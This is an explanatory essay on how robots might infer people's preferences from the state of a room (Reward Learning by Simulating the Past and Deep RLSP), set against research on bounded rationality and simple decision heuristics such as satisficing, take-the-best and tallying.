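# Inferring what people want from environments they shaped by rules of thumb

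## What does it mean to infer a goal from the way things were left?

State-based inference means trying to work out what a person wants from how they left an environment, without having watched them act. Artificial intelligence researchers study it because a machine that enters a home finds many things already arranged, and usually nobody has told it which parts of the arrangement matter. The method requires an assumption about how people choose actions to get what they want. Researchers usually assume that people choose actions close to the best available, but since the 1950s a line of work in economics and psychology has held that people often rely on simple rules instead.

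*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) illustrates the idea with a visitor who walks into a room, finds an elaborate house of cards, and at once starts to move more carefully. Lindner and Shah's explanation is that somebody must have put a lot of effort into stacking the cards, and people don't put that much effort into something they care nothing about. Past experience can hardly explain the visitor's caution, since the visitor may never have seen a house of cards before, and evolution can't either, since our ancestors didn't encounter them. Lindner and Shah add that even a visitor who wanted to knock the cards down would know that this counted as destruction.

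The tower is good evidence that someone wanted to build it, but weaker evidence that they still want it standing, since they may have enjoyed building it, taken a photograph and lost interest. It still makes sense to be careful around the tower, because rebuilding it would take hours and anyone can knock it down later if it isn't wanted.

A trace is also better evidence of what people want if it took effort to make. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that apples in a basket beside a tree got there because somebody picked them, so it is reasonable to think that somebody wanted apples. Dust settles on a vase almost regardless of what people want, so a dusty vase is not evidence that anyone wanted dust.

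### States, actions and rewards

A smaller household example lets us turn the visitor's hunch into a calculation. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that a woman, Alice, has been walking around a room with a breakable vase in the middle. A robot arrives afterwards and finds the vase intact.

A state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where Alice stands, where the carpets lie, and whether the vase is intact. An action is something she can do in a state, such as stepping left. The dynamics determine what happens after she acts, or how probable each outcome is. In this room, stepping onto the vase breaks it. A policy is a decision rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The reward function gives each state a number representing how much Alice wants it. If she cares about the vase,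 a state where it is broken gets a lower number than an otherwise identical state where it is intact.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that maximizes reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, instead infers the reward function from observed behavior. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey IRL alongside a branch of econometrics that independently developed much the same mathematics. Both fields assume that people act to maximize expected reward. That assumption can be useful where records of choices are plentiful. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

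The robot in Alice's room has no such record. It never sees her cross the floor and has only one state to infer from.

### Why the vase is evidence only given a model of Alice

Bayes' rule describes how the robot should revise its opinion of what Alice wants:

P(reward | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | reward) × P(reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the total over all candidate reward functions turns the results into probabilities. P(reward), the prior, is how plausible a reward function was before the robot looked at the room. P(evidence | reward), the likelihood, is the probability that the room would look this way if Alice had that reward function.

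Most of the difficulty lies in the likelihood. Many different histories could have ended in the room as the robot finds it, and Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all of them:

P(state | reward) = Σ over histories of P(first state) × Π over steps of [ P(action | state, reward) × P(next state | state, action) ]

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, looks for the reward function that maximizes this sum. The reward function affects the sum only through Alice's policy, which gives the probability of each action. The dynamics are the same whether she loves the vase or hates it. So the robot can't infer her wishes from the vase, or from anything else in the state, without a rule that turns wishes into actions. This rule is called the human model, or the planner in some papers.

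The usual choice is the noisy optimizer, also known as the Boltzmann-rational agent:

P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

Q(a), the value of action a, is the total reward Alice can expect if she takes a and then keeps choosing in the same way. β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect optimizer. Only the product of β and the difference in value matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. For a fixed positive β, Alice's choices go from nearly random to nearly always right as the difference in value grows.

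Suppose that on each crossing she can walk straight through the vase or go round it, and that going round costs one unit of reward in extra steps. If she is indifferent to the vase, Q(straight) = 0 and Q(round) = −1. If she cares, and a broken vase costs her 4, then Q(straight) = −4 and Q(round) = −1. With β = 1, an indifferent Alice goes round with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁰ + e⁻¹) = 0.27. An Alice who cares does so with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻¹) = 0.95. A robot that began with even odds and knows that she crossed once should now put the probability that she cares at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.27), or 0.78. Other values of β lead to other conclusions from the same vase:

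| β | P(goes round), if indifferent | P(goes round), if she cares | Belief that she cares, after one crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

More crossings quickly strengthen the case. If Alice has crossed five times, choosing afresh each time, and the vase is still whole, the belief at β = 1 rises to 0.998. But Lindner and Shah note that the room would look the same whatever Alice thought of carpets, so the likelihoods are equal and the robot's belief about carpets stays at its prior.

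It is less clear what the noise represents. One reading is that Alice makes mistakes. Econometricians usually prefer another reading, described by Rawat and Rust, in which she chooses without error but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, so her choices only look random from outside. Both readings give the same formula for the probabilities. In both, Alice is steering toward what she wants, so Shah and colleagues treat the state of a lived-in environment as "already optimized for what humans want".

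A messy room is a difficult case for this kind of inference. Shah and Krasheninnikov acknowledge that if Alice's room is a mess, the reward function inferred from it will not favor tidiness. The algorithm treats the mess as evidence that she doesn't much mind it, although there could be other explanations.

### Choosing without optimizing

Bounded rationality is decision making under limits of time, information and computation. The idea owes most to Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon objected that the rational man of economic theory has to value every possible outcome, rank them all consistently, and know at least how probable each one is. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when a choice is at all complex. In chess, for example, eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. In a rough trial,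 Simon cut the number to examine to fewer than a hundred by looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one.

Satisficing, which Simon proposed in place of optimizing, means examining options in order and taking the first that is good enough. The threshold for "good enough" is called the aspiration level, and it tends to rise when acceptable options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller would rather get $25,000 than $16,000, but may have to answer each offer before seeing the next. Working out the best threshold would take almost complete knowledge of future offers, so the seller starts with a high one and adjusts it as offers come in.

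A stranger who learns only that the house sold for $16,000 can conclude that the seller's threshold was no higher than that on the day of the sale. The stranger can't tell from the price alone whether a better offer would have come the following week. The outcome depends on the order in which offers arrived as well as on what the seller wanted. The market determines that order here, but Simon conceded that there was no theory to predict which moves a chess player would examine first. The same could be true of someone deciding where to put the pans in a kitchen.

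Satisficing is one example of a heuristic, a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. In *Bounding rationality to the world*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) describe heuristics as built from rules for searching, stopping the search and deciding, and they stress that the stopping rule need not compute costs or benefits. Heuristics therefore differ from what economists call optimization under constraints. A used-car buyer who optimizes under constraints stops looking once the costs of searching further would outweigh the benefits. To stop at that point, the buyer has to predict what further searching would turn up, which can be more mentally demanding than the unbounded rationality that optimization under constraints was meant to replace.

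Ecological rationality is the fit between a heuristic and the structure of the setting where it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of birds that eat insects. Where many insects are on plants and few are in the air, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that catches them in flight, but elsewhere the reverse may be true. On this view, nobody can call a heuristic rational or irrational without looking at where it is used. Simon compared the mind's computing capacity and the task environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

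Psychologists have long disagreed about how much credit heuristics deserve. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) thought them generally useful but prone to serious, predictable errors. They compared them to judging distance partly by sharpness, which works because farther objects look blurrier, but makes things seem too far away in haze. In one of their experiments, participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given person was an engineer should have been about 5.4 times higher in the first condition, but participants gave essentially the same answers in both.

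Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that such studies judged people's reasoning by needlessly narrow standards and explained the results with heuristics too vague to test. He and Todd also point to experiments in which overconfidence, one of the best-known biases, disappeared when researchers drew questions at random from an environment instead of selecting them. Kahneman and Tversky regarded the dispute as largely one of terminology. Both sides can find support in Simon, who wrote that people satisfice because they lack the wits to maximize, but also insisted that explaining their behavior requires studying their environment as well as their minds.

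The two schools suggest different ways to infer a person's goals from a room. If heuristics are mainly a source of bias, one might keep modeling the person as an optimizer and correct the model for known errors. If heuristics are well suited to the settings where people use them, it makes more sense to start from the rule and the setting. The noisy optimizer looks doubtful in either case, because its mistakes are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. A person who relies on a heuristic tends to make the same choice whenever the same cues are present, and can repeat a serious mistake for years.

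Alice might be such a person. Suppose she learned as a child to keep to the walls when she crosses a room, and now does so everywhere. She walks around the vase with probability 1 whether or not she cares about it. The likelihoods are equal, so even odds should stay even after five crossings or five hundred. A robot that models her as a noisy optimizer with β = 1 will be 99.8 percent sure after five crossings that she cares about the vase. It may happen to be right, perhaps because her parents taught her the habit because they owned vases, but it has considered only the vase and not where the rule came from. What can an observer conclude from a room if the person who arranged it was following a simple rule?

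## How does an algorithm read preferences off a single state?

Shah and colleagues designed an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) for the robot in Alice's room. If Alice kept to the walls out of habit, she would mislead RLSP about her preferences.

### From a room to a set of weights

The robot starts with a list of features, which are things it can measure in any state, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a state is the weighted sum:

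reward(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Learning what Alice wants now means learning the weights, θ. Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand and gave the robot the exact dynamics of the room. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but a robot that sees only one state needs them. Without the dynamics, it can hardly tell what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. It also needs a short list of features, because otherwise it could explain any room by supposing that Alice wanted exactly that room.

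The robot also needs a planning horizon T, the number of steps Alice took before it arrived. For a given θ, RLSP computes the value of each of her actions by working back from the last step to the first, and turns those values into the policy of a noisy optimizer with β = 1. It can then add up the probabilities of all the T-step histories that end in the observed state, s₀. The θ that makes this total as large as possible is the maximum-likelihood estimate:

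θ* = argmax over θ of ln P(s₀ | θ)

RLSP finds it by gradient ascent. It starts with a guess at θ, works out in which direction ln P(s₀ | θ) rises fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. The gradient, written ∇, is a weighted sum over simulated pasts:

∇ ln P(s₀ | θ) = Σ over pasts of P(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln P(past, s₀ | θ)

Ordinary IRL would need only the last factor, for the one history it had watched. RLSP needs it for every history that could have produced the room, weighted by how probable that history is given the room and the current guess. In a small room it can do the sum exactly by dynamic programming, without listing the histories one by one. Where actions have certain outcomes, the last factor is a difference:

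(features added up along this past) − (features expected from a noisy optimizer with weights θ, starting from the same place)

So if the simulated pasts contain fewer broken vases than the current θ predicts, the weight on broken vases goes down.

In the single crossing from before, going round the vase lowers the reward by one unit. Let w be the weight on a broken vase, counted once. At w = 0, a noisy optimizer breaks the vase with probability 0.73. The robot finds it whole, so the gradient is 0 − 0.73 and w falls. At w = −4 the gradient is only −0.05, but it never reaches zero, so w would keep falling forever without a prior. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which pulls the weights toward zero. With a standard deviation of 1, w settles at −0.60 after one crossing and at −1.68 after five.

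Optimization enters only through Alice's policy, which the gradient uses both to determine which pasts are plausible and to predict the features Alice would have accumulated with weights θ. If Alice keeps to the walls regardless of what she wants, the expected number of broken vases is zero at every w. The gradient should then be zero, and w should stay at its prior value. RLSP lowers w because, under its model, an Alice who didn't care about the vase would have walked through it most of the time.

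The algorithm also assumes that Alice planned to be finished when the robot arrived, because the values of her actions include reward only up to that moment.

### Five small rooms

An inferred reward function is awkward to test directly. RLSP usually assigns the observed state a very high reward, so a robot that maximizes the inferred reward may just stand still. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot an incomplete specified reward, such as one that covered reaching a purple door but left out the vases. They added the inferred reward to it and checked whether the robot then did what Alice wanted. The rooms were gridworlds, simple boards on which an agent moves from square to square.

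"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" compares RLSP with three other methods. The first follows only the specified reward, and the second also penalizes any change in the features. The third is relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalizes a robot for making other states harder to reach. The table shows results for a robot that knows where Alice started.

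| Room | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, train included in the task | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, train left out of the task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
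| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the toy train room, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot that penalizes any change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, because the train would have moved regardless of what Alice wanted.

The battery room shows why it can help to infer what Alice wanted. She started with two batteries and now has one, and the train is still running. Both penalty methods treat using up a battery as damage. RLSP infers that she wants the train to run, so the robot puts in the other battery. It also infers that she dislikes batteries, because the two preferences are nearly indistinguishable in this room.

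RLSP fails with the far-away vase because Alice had no reason to go near it. The vase being intact is therefore no evidence that she cares about vases, so the weight on vases stays near zero and the robot walks through it. Surprisingly, giving RLSP less information helped. When Shah and colleagues let Alice's starting point be anywhere in the room, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it. The same change removed a small spurious preference for carpets in the first room, which RLSP had inferred because the few routes open to Alice from her known starting point mostly crossed carpets.

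### Two apples in a hundred steps

In the apple room, the specified reward is zero, so the robot has to work out its own task. The room has three trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP infers a positive weight on apples in the basket, and the robot continues harvesting.

Shah and colleagues then tested RLSP with the wrong planning horizon. If it assumes that Alice has taken only a step or two, almost any goal could explain those steps, so the robot learns little. If it assumes too long a history, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is better evidence that Alice was careful. But it does badly with the apples. If Alice collected only two in 100 steps, RLSP infers that she hardly cared about them, because she could have collected many more. It also does badly in the battery room, because Alice would have had to wait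 until the 98th step to put the battery in, and hardly any reward function makes that likely. In the worst cases, the robot does about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone.

Shah and colleagues present this as a problem of setting the horizon T correctly, and T was wrong in their test. But a real person could easily spend 100 steps in an orchard and leave with two apples. Suppose Alice's rule is to pick until she has enough for a pie, and two apples are enough. She picks them in the first few steps and spends the rest of the afternoon reading. The basket holds two apples at the end however badly she wanted the pie. Even with the correct T, RLSP would conclude that she was almost indifferent to apples, because each apple adds the same amount to its reward function and a noisy optimizer who valued them would have kept picking.

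A new feature, such as whether the basket holds at least two apples, could fix this particular case, because an optimizer with a large weight on that feature would also stop at two. But this fix would imply that Alice has no use for a third apple, which may be false. Simon's house seller accepted an acceptable offer but would still have preferred a better one. Alice may likewise have stopped because two apples were good enough, or she may have wanted no more, and the basket looks the same either way. The difference would matter if the robot could bring her a third apple at no trouble to her.

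### Running the past backward

RLSP can add up every history only when there are few enough states to list. A simulated animal with joints has a continuous range of positions and speeds, so Lindner and Shah's Deep RLSP samples possible pasts instead. It starts from the observed state and works backward. One neural network, the inverse policy, outputs an action that could have led to this state, and another, the inverse dynamics model, outputs the state before that action. Repeating this up to ten times gives one possible past.

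The algorithm then simulates forward from the earliest state in that past, using the policy of a noisy optimizer with the current θ. It adds up the features along each run and changes θ to bring the forward totals closer to the backward ones. If the current θ implies that Alice wants to smash the vase, the forward run ends with a broken vase while the vase stays whole throughout the backward run, so the algorithm lowers the weight on broken vases. Lindner and Shah learned the forward policy with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because its objective matches the noisy optimizer's. They trained a separate network to represent each state by 30 numbers and used those numbers as the features instead of writing features by hand.

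Lindner and Shah tested Deep RLSP in the physics simulator MuJoCo on a pole to be balanced, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. They trained a policy on the true reward, took one or more states from its runs, and asked how much of the true reward Deep RLSP could recover from them. One rival, AverageFeatures, has no model of the past and simply rewards states that resemble the observed one. The other, GAIL, is an established method for imitating demonstrations, and it also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed. These are the average scores over three runs from a single observed state:

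| Task | Policy trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, falls only penalized | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Getting a cheetah to run at all from a single state is impressive. Lindner and Shah note that learning the same skill from human feedback takes 750 comparisons between pairs of behaviors. It helps that the state includes the speed of each joint, which shows which way the cheetah is moving. That is probably also why AverageFeatures does so well. On the backward run, it more than doubles Deep RLSP's score without considering how the cheetah reached that state. With ten states, Deep RLSP improves to 6,917 forward and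 7,917 backward, but AverageFeatures still reaches 12,829 on the backward run. The pole score of 303 has a standard error of 299, about what one good run and two failures would give.

Simulating the past helps more with less obvious skills. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg and creep forward, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. AverageFeatures produced no similar behavior. When the skill was a jump, Deep RLSP learned only an erratic hop from one midair state and needed 50 states to match the original jump fairly closely. In the gridworlds, again with hand-written features, Deep RLSP succeeded wherever RLSP had, while AverageFeatures incorrectly inferred that batteries should not be used up.

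The experiments test the human model under favorable conditions. In the runs scored above, Lindner and Shah used soft actor-critic both to produce the observed states and to model the "person" who had produced them. Shah and colleagues set up the gridworld rooms themselves. Neither paper tries to infer a real person's wishes from a real room, so the results show that the inference can work on traces left by an optimizer but offer little evidence about whether it works on those left by a person.

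### Where the room misleads

Some of the known limits come from errors in the robot's model of the environment's dynamics, rather than in its model of how Alice chooses. If the robot can tell a dusty vase from a clean one but doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it will infer that she wanted the dust, even if its model of her is perfect. Deep RLSP has to learn part of its dynamics from data, and Lindner and Shah found it hard to train good enough backward models. When they let it simulate up to 30 steps instead of 10, errors accumulated and the results got worse.

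RLSP can misread a plan that is still under way because it assumes that Alice was working toward the state the robot finds. Suppose the robot arrives the day before she moves house and finds the living room full of boxes. RLSP may infer that she likes living among boxes. Her plan to move would explain the boxes better, but RLSP doesn't count anything that happens after the robot arrives.

Lindner and Shah also mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. An optimizer could leave the same mess if the model included all of Bob's other tasks and how much he values them. A robot that sees only the room cannot estimate the value of his time, so it would probably underestimate how much he wants the room clean.

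Both algorithms also assume that a single agent produced the state, but most rooms are used by more than one person. If one person in a shared kitchen wants the counter clear and another keeps putting the toaster back, the toaster's position may reflect who was there last.

Some preferences leave no trace because nobody acted on them. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which people need but did not put there, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants it. They think this limitation matters little for a household robot but could matter for more capable systems.

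### Snapshots and household robots since 2021

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, study how people infer what someone is doing from a single picture. An earlier method simulated paths from every possible starting point and discarded those that missed the observed position. On a seven-by-seven board, this took over 300,000 paths for each possible goal. Chandra and colleagues trace paths backward from the observed position, as graphics software traces light back from the camera, and get comparable results with ten paths. In three behavioral studies, their model's inferences matched those of human observers.

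The method also drops the assumption that the person had finished. It treats the picture as equally likely to come from any point along the path, so in principle it could recognize a room full of boxes as the middle of a move. But it still models the person as a noisy optimizer heading for a single goal. The match with human judgments is evidence that observers reason as if people act this way, but the observers could be wrong.

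*Active Reasoning in an Open-World Environment* (2023) uses nearly the same formula to identify a vandal's goal from the traces left in a playground. The probability of each goal is proportional to the probability that a vandal with that goal would have taken the actions that left those traces. The paper compares this to setting a thief to catch a thief, because the detective needs to know how vandals make decisions. The formula does not require the vandal to be an optimizer, so it could use another model of human decision-making.

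Recent household robots mostly predict where a person would put the next object instead of inferring a reward function. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange household objects in pictures of pantries, fridges and other furniture, six times each. They then removed some objects from an arrangement and tested whether different systems could put them back. ConSOR, which uses only what is left in the current scene, chose the right surface 37 percent of the time in familiar kinds of furniture and 31 percent in new kinds. Their own system, ContextSortLM, also uses earlier arrangements by the same person, and it reached 59 percent with a 2023 version of GPT-4.

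Having only a single state may not explain the whole gap, because ContextSortLM also has a language model's general knowledge of where things go, which ConSOR lacks. TidyBot-Random, which uses a language model and one earlier arrangement but ignores the current scene, reached 44 percent. In crowded scenes, ConSOR misplaced about as many objects as TidyBot-Random did, so a well-filled shelf can be as informative as an earlier example.

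Ramachandruni and Chernova also compared real people's fridges with those of two invented users who followed fixed rules, such as keeping soda cans and eggs on the top door shelf. The real people were less consistent from one arrangement to the next. This is evidence against the idea that people remember an exact place for each item. It is weaker evidence against simpler rules, because someone who puts each item beside something similar, wherever there is room, will arrange the fridge differently each time. When 108 online raters ranked the systems' arrangements by how well they fitted a user's preferences, few of the differences between systems were significant. Ramachandruni and Chernova take this to mean that people tolerate reasonable variation. That may be right, although the raters were judging on behalf of strangers.

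For a robot that only has to put away the next mug, it may not matter whether the mugs are together because of a goal or a habit. Copying the pattern works either way, as long as the person wants to keep it. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, point out that earlier systems usually assume the objects already in a scene are in the right place. Their benchmark includes scenes with misplaced objects, and others with objects the robot should leave alone. Their system, APOLLO, learns a small model of each user and consults a language model only when it is unsure. It did better than earlier systems based on language models and made far fewer language model calls. But the users were simulated by a language model, which played ten types of householder, including one who groups everything strictly by category. Collin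 and Ayub warn against treating the results as validated human preferences.

Language models can also judge a scene without a record of the person who lives there. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in a real home that uses such a model to interpret camera images and decide whether to clean, wait or return to its dock. The model's general knowledge of homes partly replaces the noisy optimizer in RLSP, but nobody has written down its assumptions about how people choose.

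Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, return to an explicit reward function and use data from real people. They had 63 participants arrange objects in pictured kitchens and living rooms, then rate how much four considerations had guided them: fit with the space, everyday routine and ease of reach, keeping related things together, and where most people would expect to find things. Two people's arrangements overlapped by an average of 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical, so roughly four in ten objects were in the same place. Kitchens were somewhat more alike than living rooms. A robot that relied on what people usually do would therefore often be wrong about a particular home.

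Participants rated fit with the space and their own routine as the most important considerations. Fashae and colleagues cite research showing that actions repeated in the same surroundings become automatic, yet their planner treats routine as one of four terms in a weighted reward and searches for the arrangement with the highest total. For four selected participants, the planner put between 40 and 90 percent of the objects where the person had put them. For the participant who gave routine the most weight, the figure was 80 percent, and the planner's mistakes came mainly where that person's storage choices departed from the usual pattern of use.

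## Which heuristics do people use, and where do they work?

Fashae and colleagues gave routine a weight in a reward function, but a routine can also be a procedure that someone follows without weighing anything. To model people with such a procedure, a researcher has to specify it precisely enough for a computer to run. Psychologists have done this for a number of heuristics, mostly for comparing a few options using a short list of cues, which are facts that suggest the answer without guaranteeing it.

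Stating heuristics as exact procedures also avoids Gigerenzer's complaint that some are too vague to test. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) give the example of "representativeness", the idea that people judge probability by similarity. Psychologists have used it to explain two opposite beliefs: gamblers expect a run of reds to end, while basketball fans expect a player's scoring streak to continue.

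### Five rules

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two objects ranks higher on something unknown, such as which of two cities has more people. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the fast and frugal way*, proposed it as a model of how people draw such inferences. It depends on each cue's validity, which is how often the cue gives the right answer when the two objects differ on it. The procedure has three steps:

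1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that favors one object over the other.
3. Choose that object and ignore the remaining cues.

Tallying gives every cue the same weight. The person counts the cues in favor of each object, chooses the one with more, and guesses if there is a tie.

The two rules can disagree. In Newell and Shanks (2003), *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, participants predicted which of two shares would be more profitable from four yes-or-no cues about the companies. The validities moved between cues from one participant to the next, but a pair could look like this:

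| Cue | Validity | Share A | Share B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the share price been rising? | 0.80 | yes | no |
| Does the company have reserves? | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Does it invest in new projects? | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Is it an established company? | 0.69 | no | yes |

Take-the-best chooses A after one cue, while tallying chooses B by three cues to one. If the cues are independent, a cue with validity v multiplies the odds by v / (1 − v). One cue therefore multiplies the odds for A by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, and three cues multiply the odds for B by 3 × 2.33 × 2.23 = 15.6. B is the better choice with probability 15.6 / 19.6, or 0.80. Take-the-best picks the less likely share here, but by Newell and Shanks's count it does so in only 8 of the 120 possible pairs.

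In elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, a person chooses among many options by picking a desirable feature and discarding every option that lacks it, then repeating this with other features until one option is left. More important features are more likely to be picked at each step. Someone looking for a flat might rule out everything without a balcony and then everything over budget. An excellent flat with no balcony would be discarded at the first step. Because the order of features is partly random, the same person could end up with a different flat on another day even if what they want hasn't changed.

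The recognition heuristic needs even less information. Someone who has heard of only one of two objects infers that it ranks higher.

Satisficing, the rule Simon's house seller followed, means taking the first option that meets the aspiration level. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) point out in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* that satisficing limits the search for options, whereas take-the-best limits the search for facts about options that are already available.

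### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that heuristics often save effort without losing accuracy, contrary to the usual explanation that people trade one for the other. In what they call a less-is-more effect, extra information makes judgments less accurate even when it takes no effort to get and use.

A person using the recognition heuristic to judge which of two cities is larger picks the one she has heard of. Suppose there are 100 cities, and this heuristic is right 80 percent of the time when she has heard of only one of the two. When she has heard of both, she relies on other knowledge and is right 60 percent of the time, and when she has heard of neither, she guesses. If she has heard of all 100 cities, she gets 60 percent of the pairs right. If she has heard of only 50, she gets 68 percent right, because she can use recognition for about half the pairs.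 Knowing fewer cities helps her only if recognition is more reliable than her other knowledge.

A more general explanation comes from statistics. When a method learns from a sample and then makes predictions about new cases, its average squared error has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

A method may give different answers when it learns from different samples of the same environment. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the truth. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Noise is the unpredictability that no method can remove. A flexible method can match many patterns, which keeps bias low, but it also fits chance patterns in the particular sample, which raises variance.

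Gigerenzer and Brighton use London's daily temperatures in 2000 to illustrate how a simpler model can predict better than a more flexible one. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves fitted the samples better, but a fairly simple fourth-degree polynomial made the best predictions. In an artificial version where the true pattern was a third-degree polynomial, a second-degree polynomial predicted better than a tenth-degree one, even though only the tenth-degree one could match the true pattern exactly.

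Take-the-best reduces variance by ignoring how cues depend on one another. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version that re-ranks the remaining cues after each step by how well they do on the pairs still undecided. The greedy version fit known data better but was worse at predicting which of two unfamiliar German cities was larger. But in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues of steeply falling importance, the greedy version predicted better, even though take-the-best had no bias there. Ignoring the links between cues often improves prediction when data are scarce or noisy, but the benefit depends on the environment.

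### Matching the rule to the setting

Take-the-best loses no accuracy by stopping early if each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If cues are independent, a cue with validity v should have a weight equal to the logarithm of v / (1 − v). In the share problem the weights are 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.80, so the last three cues together can easily outweigh the first. If the validities were 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, the weights would be 2.94, 1.39, 0.62 and 0.20, and take-the-best would make the same choice as Bayes' rule on every pair.

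Tallying, by contrast, does well when the cues are about equally valid and overlap little. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues describe both tallying and take-the-best as approximations to Bayesian inference under extreme priors. Take-the-best suits someone who expects only one cue to matter, and tallying suits someone who expects all of them to matter about equally.

Redundant cues also favor relying on just one. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004), in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables*, worked out when a single cue beats the average of several. If k cues have an average correlation of v̄ with the outcome and r̄ with each other, the correlation between their average and the outcome is

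v̄ / √[(1 + (k − 1) r̄) / k]

Suppose three cues have correlations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 with the outcome. If they are unrelated to each other, their average has a correlation of 0.81 with the outcome and picks the better of two options about 80 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the best cue alone. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the average's correlation with the outcome falls to 0.57, and the best cue alone does slightly better. The weaker cues then add little information to the best one, and averaging gives them too much weight.

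With very few observations, people struggle to learn even which cue is best. Tallying avoids this problem because a person using it only has to learn whether each cue counts for or against an option. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, calculated that after a single informative example, a person using one cue can expect at least 83 percent of the maximum accuracy possible with that cue.

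Recognition works where better-known things tend to rank higher, as they do when cities are ranked by size. Satisficing with a quickly chosen aspiration level works well where options are disappearing, as in a seasonal mating pool, because spending too long learning what is available leaves fewer to choose from.

### The competitions

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested several rules on 20 real-world datasets in 1999. The problems included which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two mammals slept longer. They compared the rules with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights. Each method learned from half of a dataset, and they then tested it on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer report these averages:

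| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known data best, but its accuracy dropped nine points on new data, compared with four for take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do five to ten points worse than regression.

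They also describe a harder contest on the German cities, between take-the-best and a neural network, nearest-neighbor methods and decision trees. In an early version, the complex methods caught up when they learned from more than about 40 percent of the cities. But the researchers had included those same cities in the test, which rewards overfitting. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best did better than the others at every sample size.

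The advantage over regression partly depends on how the researchers coded the cues. The results in the table use yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a university. Hogarth and Karelaia note that when the original researchers used exact numbers where they had them, regression and take-the-best both reached 76 percent. A numerical cue almost always differs between two objects, so take-the-best then effectively uses only the single best cue.

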